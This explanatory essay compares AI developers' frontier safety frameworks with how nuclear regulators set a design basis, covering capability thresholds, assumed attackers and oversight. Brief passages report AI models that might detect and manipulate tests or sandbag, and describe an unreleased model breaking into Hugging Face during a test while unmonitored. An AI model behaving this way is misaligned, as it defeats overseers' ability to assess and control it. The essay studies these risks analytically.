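# How frontier safety frameworks choose the worst case they design against

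## Frontier safety frameworks and their assumed worst case

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework all do much the same job. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these documents.

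Most frontier safety frameworks cover a narrow range of harms. The most common in METR's survey are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Other company policies usually cover lesser harms, though the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, for example, also deals with insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own that way, although California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

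### From test to decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, theft of its weights, or harmful actions by the model itself. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards.

Some examples make this less abstract. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described a plan for four layers of protection against misuse:

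- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers in real time
- slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact
- a rapid response whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, meaning an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should refuse

Against theft, the same plan had several people approve any access to the weights, and it included fake weights as bait for intruders.

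The developer tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, applies the safeguards they require, and decides whether to proceed. OpenAI followed these four steps with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open up unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches either threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

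On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached this level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

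So the highest threshold did not bar Astra from release, and the framework did not require it to. A threshold changes what the developer must do before going ahead. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough, and on who judges that. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all keep the final decision inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

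A model may be able to do more than a test shows. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out its full ability. Meta typically tests a version of the model without its safety measures, and gives it the tools that the planned product would have, to find an upper bound on the risk. METR found commitments to thorough elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

Anthropic's procedure has become looser than this outline. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with measures the company plans to take by itself and measures it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

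Comparing a model with a threshold can also take considerable judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, the company published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The two conclusions are compatible, since only the first was about a particular model.

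A developer can also pause when no threshold requires it to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

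### The three assumptions

Whether safeguards are good enough depends on what they have to protect against. Every framework therefore makes assumptions, stated or not, about what the model can do, how strong the attackers are, and what the model may do unprompted. The assumed worst case is the most severe combination of these that the safeguards should withstand.

Developers express their assumption about ability partly through the thresholds they choose. In a passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. A path that nobody foresaw therefore gets no threshold. Frameworks also differ in which abilities they cover. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025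 and deals with it through other rules, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning.

Anthropic assumes a different attacker for each danger. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are individuals or fairly small teams with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends safeguards that hold even against users backed by top-tier states and against malicious insiders, up to and including the company's chief executive.

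Small changes in wording can move this bound. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to ASL-3, the security standard it then applied to its more dangerous models. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders. After the change, Anthropic could have fully met the standard and still had its model weights stolen by a sophisticated employee.

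The remaining assumption concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on. Meta instead asks whether its own means of control might fail, namely its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. It does not try to list the harms an uncontrolled system might cause, many of which it thinks nobody could foresee.

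OpenAI put several such behaviours in its Research Categories, including undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance. It was still working out the threats in these areas and how to test for them, so they do not trigger safeguards the way the High and Critical thresholds do. According to METR's survey, the framework of the Emirati company G42 covers only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A framework that leaves out misbehaviour by the model implicitly makes the mildest assumption about it, that the model will do nothing seriously harmful unless a person wants it to.

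These assumptions depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to others. A more capable model is more worth stealing, so it presumably attracts stronger attackers. A model that can tell when it is being tested may look weaker or better behaved than it is, which can lead the developer to misjudge its ability too. Anthropic expects to keep sabotage risk within its own criteria but does not guarantee this, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario and that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

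### An assumption that was too mild

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

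OpenAI says its safeguards would have worked, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, the safeguards were adequate for their intended job of protecting public products, and the mistake was assuming that this particular model did not need monitoring at this stage. The monitoring that OpenAI has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. Developers might be tempted to avoid that extra computing by concluding that some models are harmless enough to go unmonitored.

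OpenAI responded by broadening its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### Origins and versions

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so. Besides the four developers in the table below, they were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

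In the summer of 2026 the four main frameworks stood as follows:

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | none on its title page |

Meta's version 2 is probably from 2026, since METR's December 2025 survey still lists the previous version, under the older title Frontier AI Framework.

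Developers revise their frameworks at very different rates. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026 alone. OpenAI has published two in all, and on August 18, 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. In a companion document published on May 28 about its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

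### The engineering counterpart

Nuclear engineers make the same kind of choice when they set a plant's "design basis", the set of postulated events that they must show the plant can survive. More severe events are "beyond design basis", and the plant may or may not withstand them.

AI developers do not seem to use the term "design basis threat" in their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI write of threat models, Meta of threat scenarios and catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind of critical capability levels. The closest parallel is probably a recommendation in Anthropic's policy that, once AI can automate AI research, security should hold against the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. It describes the attackers who might steal model weights, much as a design basis threat describes those who might attack a nuclear site, but Anthropic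 does not specify their numbers or equipment.

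## How engineers set and revise a design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis begins as a list of things that might go wrong, called design-basis events. In the United States, these range from ordinary upsets, such as the loss of a power line, to earthquakes, floods and serious accidents inside the plant. The serious accidents are called design-basis accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, states in its glossary entry *Design-basis accident* that a facility must withstand such a postulated accident without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety.

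In the 1950s and 1960s, regulators used a simpler standard, the "maximum credible accident", which was the worst single accident they found believable. They used it mainly to decide how far a reactor should be from a town. Designing against one accident is not enough, because no single accident is the worst for every part of a plant. For example, a burst cooling pipe is the hardest test of the emergency pumps, while a control rod shooting out of the core is harder on the fuel. "Credible" is also vague enough that two competent engineers could disagree about it indefinitely.

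The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study these accidents to learn what a design can withstand.

An accident that starts within the design basis can also go beyond it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped and a relief valve stuck open. The plant's safety systems could have handled this, but the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

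### Two ways to choose the bound

The older approach, which engineers call deterministic, is to pick a severe event and analyze it under pessimistic assumptions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that deterministic methods assess safety without considering how probable an event is. *Accidents and Transients*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, lists some of the events that designers postulate: the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel breaks, a control rod flies out of the core, or the largest pump driving water through the core seizes.

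In the traditional American calculation for a broken pipe, the engineer assumes that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard curve predicts, and that the plant loses its outside electricity. Under the single-failure criterion, the engineer also assumes that one component of the safety equipment fails, and chooses the one whose failure would worsen the accident most.

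Suppose the core needs 100 litres of emergency water a second. Two pumps that each deliver 50 litres a second would supply enough if both worked, but they fail the criterion because losing one halves the supply. Two 100-litre pumps pass, and so do three 50-litre pumps. Under all these assumptions, the calculation must still show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

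This method has served the industry fairly well, and it has a great advantage in that engineers can use it without knowing how often large pipes break. But it produces a margin of unknown size, and it protects best against independent failures. If two pumps each fail on one demand in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail together on one demand in a million. That figure no longer holds if the pumps stand in the same basement, because a single flood can disable both.

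The alternative is to choose a frequency first and then design for the event that matches it. Engineers usually express the frequency as a return period. A 1-in-100-year flood is one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. It does not arrive on a timetable, and a plant that runs for decades gives it many chances. If the return period is T years and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

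1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

For T = 100 and n = 40, the chance of forty years without a flood is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so the chance of at least one flood is about 33%. For a 1-in-10,000-year flood, the chance over the same forty years is about 0.4%.

| Return period | One site, 40 years | One site, 80 years | 60 independent sites, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 33% | 55% | almost certain |
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | 7.7% | 91% |
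| 10,000 years | 0.4% | 0.8% | 21% |

The last column matters most to a regulator. An event that is very unlikely for any single plant owner has about a one-in-five chance of striking at least one site in a fleet of sixty. That figure covers only one type of hazard, and earthquakes and storms add to the risk.

Nobody has 10,000 years of flood records, so a frequency is less exact than it looks beside the word "credible". Suppose a site has a hundred years of measurements and no flood above a certain height. The chance of such a record is 99% if the true return period for that height is 10,000 years, and still 90% if it is only 1,000 years. Engineers can hardly tell the two cases apart from the record, although floods above that height are ten times as frequent in the second. They fill the gap with records from neighbouring places, physical models, and geological traces such as sand left by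 old tsunamis. Their estimate depends heavily on which of these they accept.

American practice mixes the two approaches and is moving toward frequencies. Plants licensed under the older rules rely largely on deterministic analysis, while a new set of rules, issued in March 2026, requires applicants to make a comprehensive risk assessment (NRC, *The Sunset Rule*, 2026). In July the NRC proposed changing the older rules to define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events by how often the initiating event occurs. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in August, sketches three treatments. Some events get the traditional conservative analysis. For others, the engineer may assume realistic conditions, with all equipment working unless the event itself disables it. The rest get no regulatory treatment unless another rule requires an evaluation.

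The line between the first two groups matters because engineers drop their harsh assumptions about an event that crosses it. For instance, they no longer have to assume that an unrelated piece of equipment fails during the event. Engineers who use realistic assumptions must still look for "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly bigger event does much more damage. The slides give no figures for the thresholds.

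The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Some conservatism is surely unnecessary, but a deterministic analysis does not show which part, and a frequency estimate for a rare event can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

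### An attacker described in a regulation

For deliberate attacks, the NRC describes an attacker rather than using a standard accident or a frequency. This description, the design basis threat, has been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979, and plants must be able to defend against it "with high assurance".

The current text is in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. It covers two crimes, sabotage that releases radiation and the theft of material suitable for nuclear weapons. For sabotage, the attackers have these attributes:

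- They have good training, including military skills, and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the equipment that matters.
- They have help from a knowledgeable insider, who may pass on information, disable alarms or join in the violence.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers and accurate long-range fire, along with explosives and incapacitating agents.
- They can use vehicles on land and water to bring people and equipment close to vital areas.
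- They can attack as one group or several, through one entrance or many, and can use stealth, deception and diversions.

The regulation adds an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat and a cyber attack. Either bomb may accompany an armed assault.

The NRC's published rule gives no number of attackers and no weight for the bombs. The NRC keeps such details in restricted documents, which it shares only with plant operators and others who need them. If it published a figure of, say, eight attackers, a group could bring nine. As a result, the public can check which kinds of attack are on the list but not how strong they are.

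The NRC's commissioners set the design basis threat on the advice of staff who study intelligence about terrorist groups. They also limit it to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to face. The bound therefore depends partly on what attackers can do and partly on what a company can fairly be asked to pay for, and these may differ widely.

The government is responsible for defending against threats above that limit. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, has since 1967 exempted a reactor's owner from having to protect against attacks by such an enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor adopted this rule after an opponent of two planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida argued that they should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. It reasoned, sensibly, that countries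 have armed forces for this purpose and that a power company cannot build its own air defence. The new licensing rules of 2026 repeat the exclusion in *Attacks and destructive acts*.

But the exclusion depends on who the attacker is, and a plant's guards can see only what the attacker does. A squad of trained saboteurs with rifles and explosives could be a terrorist cell or a foreign commando unit. The problem is worse for a cyber attack, where the victim may take months to find out who was responsible. The rule also relieves the owner of responsibility without obliging the government to have suitable defences ready at each plant. RAND's security levels for AI model weights, by contrast, extend to attacks by the most capable states.

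### Mock attacks

A written threat is of limited use unless somebody checks that plants can defeat it. The NRC tests this with force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach and disable vital equipment. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the agency has run them since 1991. Each plant used to have one every eight years, then every three years after September 2001.

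On April 3, 2026, the commissioners approved a plan for plant owners to take over the exercises from 2028 while the NRC observes. The NRC will still pick the target inside the plant. It will stop grading the outcome as "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate", and will spend between 149 and 170 hours a year on these inspections, down from 287. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that owners know their plants better than the agency does and can make the scenarios more realistic. Groom also expects both sides to learn more once they stop thinking about who won.

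I would not dismiss either point, a sceptic might say, and still want the grades back.

The company will help plan the test it has to pass, and without a grade, outsiders lose the simplest sign of whether it passed.

A further proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would keep the attacker in section 73.1 as the standard but change what is required of the guards. It would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site, and with the commissioners' prior approval an owner could rely entirely on the police or other armed forces from outside. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually, although every site would still hold at least one a year.

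Owners could also choose a new objective, which is to prevent a release of radiation above set dose limits. At present they must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the new objective, an owner would look for "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that the assumed attackers could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly lead to such a release. If the plant had none, even assuming that no guards or operators stepped in, it would be exempt from most of the physical security rules. This makes good sense for a small reactor that physically cannot release much radiation. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate.

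UCS physicist Edwin Lyman objects in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than Three Mile Island did. He also doubts that local police have the training or the time to replace a dedicated force. The NRC answers that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true, but it is only one way to comply, and an owner could look for a cheaper one. Whether or not Lyman is right, the protection a plant gets from its design basis threat can change considerably even if the description of the attacker stays the same.

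### The revision after September 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers, working in four teams and prepared to die, used airliners as weapons. In April 2003 the NRC issued an order revising the design basis threat to include more attackers, a wider range of weapons and larger vehicle bombs. Orders take effect quickly and can stay partly secret, so plants began to strengthen their defences long before the public regulation changed.

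The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this revision in a March 2006 report and found the process generally logical. The NRC's threat analysts had based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do. The number of attackers in the final version roughly matched their advice, but some of the weapons did not. The analysts had sent a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected to several items, and they later changed some of their recommendations.

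NRC officials said that they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence. The auditors did not show otherwise, but they objected that the process made it look as though the industry's view of what it could afford to defend against had influenced an assessment of what terrorists could do. They recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners write down criteria for what a private guard force should reasonably have to face. Both changes would be easy to make. Cost is a legitimate consideration, but if analysts consider it while they are still estimating the threat, nobody can later tell how much protection the agency gave up to limit costs.

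The public regulation followed on March 19, 2007, five and a half years after the September 11 attacks. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the rule covered attacks by land, water and internet, and added the phrase "willing to kill or be killed" to describe attackers. It left out attacks from the air. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the rule in court that May (*Petition for Review*, 2007) and lost in 2009.

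The NRC left aircraft out of the design basis threat and relied on the government to stop hijackers through airport checks and locked cockpits, but it still required plants to limit the damage if those measures failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes a March 2009 rule that required plants to prepare for large fires and have procedures for specific aircraft threats. A few months later, a second rule required the designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and show that the core would stay cool or that the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, would remain intact.

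The NRC treated such a crash as beyond the design basis, and that classification mattered seventeen years later, in April 2026, when the agency gave the second rule an expiry date. The rule will lapse on April 8, 2027 unless the agency extends it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). Some members of the public objected that safety would suffer. The NRC replied that it had never considered the rule necessary for adequate protection, the legal minimum, so it did not have to show that protection would remain adequate without it. It added that hijacking an airliner has become harder and that the rule's costs may no longer be worth the benefit, now that many companies want to build new designs.

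The hijacking argument reflects a real change in the risk. The legal argument is weaker because it rests entirely on how the agency classified the rule in 2009. The NRC also argues that another regulation already requires plants to cope with the fires and explosions a crash could cause. Critics noted that this regulation covers the response after a crash, whereas the aircraft rule made designers consider the building beforehand. The agency partly conceded this when it described the aircraft rule as a way to limit damage by design, leaving operators with less to do.

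### The revision after Fukushima

Tepco first designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The figure came from waves that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 Tepco used a newer method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to raise the figure to 5.7 metres, and modified some pumps.

The same year, a government research body concluded that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, including the stretch opposite the plant. In 2008 Tepco's engineers modelled such an earthquake and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Managers regarded the calculation as hypothetical, asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further, and built no new defences in the meantime. Tepco presented the result to the regulator on March 7, 2011.

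The tsunami came four days later and reached about 14 to 15 metres at the site, where the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. The plant had come through the earthquake reasonably well, with its diesel generators running, but the water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries together. Only one generator on the site kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

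This was a beyond-design-basis event by definition, since the wave was more than twice the height in the design basis. Tepco, the plant's owner, already had a calculation that came within about a metre or two of the wave's actual height, but no rule required a decision based on it. Under Japan's guidelines, owners were supposed to consider tsunamis that were very rare but still reasonable to expect. The guidelines gave no frequency, so Tepco could keep questioning whether a 15.7-metre wave was reasonable to expect. Even a partial response, such as watertight doors or a generator on higher ground, might have prevented much of the damage at modest cost.

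In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a similar loss of power. In August 2019 it made the requirements permanent in section 50.155 of its rules. The first part of that section assumes that a plant has lost alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, as it might after an extreme flood or earthquake, and requires the owner to keep the fuel cool anyway. A conventional design basis would instead specify a larger flood or a stronger earthquake for the plant to withstand. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more.

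The second part covers the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. The NRC traces this part to its earlier rules on aircraft and security. These plans also do not depend on what caused the fire or explosion.

The 2019 rule has a serious weakness, though, because it requires owners to reasonably protect the emergency equipment only against natural events as large as those in the original design basis. The NRC had also asked plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and most found that some type of flood could exceed that basis. A draft of the rule would have made owners protect the equipment against the new figures, but the commissioners removed this requirement by three votes to two. The gap is odd, because a flood larger than the original design basis is exactly when owners would need the equipment. It is smaller than it sounds, since the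 commissioners could still order improvements at individual plants, and portable equipment is easier to move out of the way than switchboards in a basement.

### Why attackers are harder to bound than floods

Most of the methods that work for natural hazards are unreliable against attackers, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can find out what a defense was built to withstand.

The return period is the first part of the method to fail when the hazard is a deliberate attack. Floods occur at a site at roughly the same rate whatever engineers build there, although climate change slowly shifts that rate. The rate of attacks depends on how attractive and how weak the target looks, and on who holds a grudge. If nobody has attacked a site through its north gate in a century, that may be only because nobody thought of it. Before 2001 there was no record of hijackers flying airliners into buildings,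 so an analyst who counted past cases would have put the frequency close to zero.

The single-failure criterion is reasonable when failures are independent, but attackers try to cause several failures at once. They can cut the power, jam the radios and hit both pumps in the same minute. They may also respond to a better defence in one place by attacking another, which natural hazards such as floods do not do.

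Attackers do have limits, because every extra member of a team is another person who might talk or attract the police, and heavy weapons are hard to buy quietly. A description of people, skills and equipment therefore works better than a frequency, since it bounds what an attacker can bring without predicting how often one will come. But these limits can change quickly, as when a weapon gets cheaper, and the description then has to be revised. Small armed drones are now an obvious example, and the American design basis threat still includes no attack from the air.

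### What a sound design basis needs

These cases suggest six features:

- It names the events it covers. People could argue about aircraft in 2007 because they could read the list and see that aircraft were not on it.
- It states the rule that decides where the list ends, whether that is an annual frequency or the strongest attacker a private force should face. Without one, an unwelcome estimate can stay under study for years.
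- It includes margin above the bound, most of all where damage jumps suddenly. Water one metre below the switchboards does nothing, and water one metre above them can destroy the plant.
- Someone other than the operator sets the bound and judges the tests. The operator knows the plant best and should have its say, preferably on the record and after the analysts have finished estimating the threat.
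- It has triggers for reopening, fixed in advance: a new estimate above the bound, a new kind of attack, or simply the passing of a certain number of years. The American revisions of 2026 followed presidential orders to reduce regulatory burdens, so they started from the cost of the rules more than from any news about the hazards.
- It provides for what lies beyond it, with plans that work whatever the cause and equipment that the same event will not destroy.

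No country's nuclear rules fully include all six. The United States is strong on the first and has put serious effort into the last, but its record on the fourth is mixed and may be getting worse.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes some of these features for AI. It borrows from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. A developer planning to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation would first need the regulator's permission, and would have to estimate how the model's abilities would grow. During training, the two would draw up a "certification basis". The regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and could release the model only if it met every requirement.

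This would give AI a written list and an outside authority, and it would largely settle the standard before anyone had a finished model to defend. Someone would still have to decide which dangers belong on the list, which *Certified Safe* counts among the main obstacles, along with the difficulty of designing experiments that reliably show a requirement has been met. Reactor designers can at least draw on decades of operation and well-understood physics to work out what might break.

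The proposal also cites the safety record of American airlines, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication. But the same system certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in the new flight-control software and respond within seconds, but it had not allowed for the many confusing alarms that the crews of both aircraft faced.

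## Capability thresholds and the people a model might help

AI developers mostly start from a disaster they want to prevent and work back to the capability that would let someone cause it, whereas a reactor designer starts from an event, such as a burst pipe, and works forward to the damage it could do. The developers' capability thresholds usually include an assumption about who the model would help. A model counts as dangerous because it would let, for example, a science graduate or a well-funded team do something they couldn't do before.

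### Deriving a threshold

Of the four main developers, Meta explains the procedure in the most detail. It first names the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, then look for "threat scenarios", which are chains of events that might be enough to cause one of those outcomes. For each scenario, they identify the abilities a model would need, then design tests to see how much a model could contribute.

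Meta's treatment of fraud illustrates this approach and is safer to describe in detail than a weapon. The outcome it considers is huge financial loss from long-running scams, including those in which a swindler spends weeks winning a victim's trust. Criminals already find victims, play believable characters and move the money out of reach, but they need people to run the accounts and launder the proceeds, which limits how many victims they can handle. Meta looks for the largest of these bottlenecks and considers which of them AI could remove. Its list of abilities includes creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms with very little human help, and moving money through chains of accounts while avoiding anti-laundering controls.

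Some simple arithmetic shows why the bottleneck matters so much. Suppose a plot has five independent stages and fails if any one of them fails. The plotters have a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 1.5% chance at the fifth. Their overall chance is about 1%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.015 ≈ 0.01

A model that raises the chance of completing the hard stage to 50% raises the overall chance of success to about 33%, while one that makes success at a single easy stage certain raises it only to 1.1%. A developer can therefore define its threshold by the hard stage and mostly ignore the others.

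If the plotters instead have a 40% chance at every stage, their overall chance is again about 1%, but no single stage is the main obstacle. Raising one stage to 90% increases the total to only 2.3%, while modest help that raises every stage to 60% increases it to nearly 8%. A threshold based on one crucial ability would miss a model that helps a little at every stage. Experts disagree about which case better describes biological weapons, and much of the argument over Anthropic's latest weapons threshold is about this question.

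Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states the last step of the derivation most strictly, defining a threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The word "minimal" makes the rule cautious, because a model can reach the threshold and still cause no harm if an attacker lacks money, materials or nerve. If Google also included an ability that attackers could easily supply themselves, a model without that ability could give them everything they lacked and still stay below the threshold.

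Outsiders cannot check this, because the published levels do not list the abilities. For weapons, Google refers to the help a model gives "in reference scenarios" but does not describe the scenarios. Meta gives examples of enabling abilities but withholds the detailed steps, since it is still working out how to balance openness against security. The security concern is reasonable, much like the NRC's about its design basis threat, but without these details the public cannot tell how much help a developer considers too much.

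A threshold in words still needs a test. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple exercises, each with a single target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is no higher than moderate. Ten attempts are generous. If the model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, then

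1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

gives p ≈ 0.13, so a model that fails seven times out of eight would still go on to harder tests. Until it has taken them, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk. The harder tests include breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish. A model that manages this without setting off any of the standard alarms would be an example of high risk.

The derivation started with an attack that causes mass casualties or great financial loss, and it has led to a test on a simulated office network with ordinary defences. A model's success on this test is good evidence that it is dangerous, but failure is weaker evidence that it is safe, because a real attacker might take a route that the simulation leaves out.

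### Which harms qualify

Before deriving a threshold, a developer has to decide which outcomes deserve one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five tests for this:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
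- **Net new:** without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Meta's list is nearly the same, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own list drew partly on an earlier version of Meta's. Meta has no separate test of measurability, but it counts an outcome as plausible only if testers can simulate a scenario leading to it, which has much the same effect. Meta does not define "catastrophic" with a number.

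Google's and Anthropic's frameworks do not include a comparable list. Google picks the areas where early research suggests significant or severe risks are most likely. Anthropic requires its periodic risk reports to state how the company chose which threats to assess.

Companies have to filter somehow, because none can test carefully for every conceivable misuse. An old kind of harm such as fraud can still pass the "net new" test if a model makes it possible at a scale and price that no gang could previously manage. The tests of measurability and speed are harder to defend, because slow or hard-to-measure harms can be just as severe.

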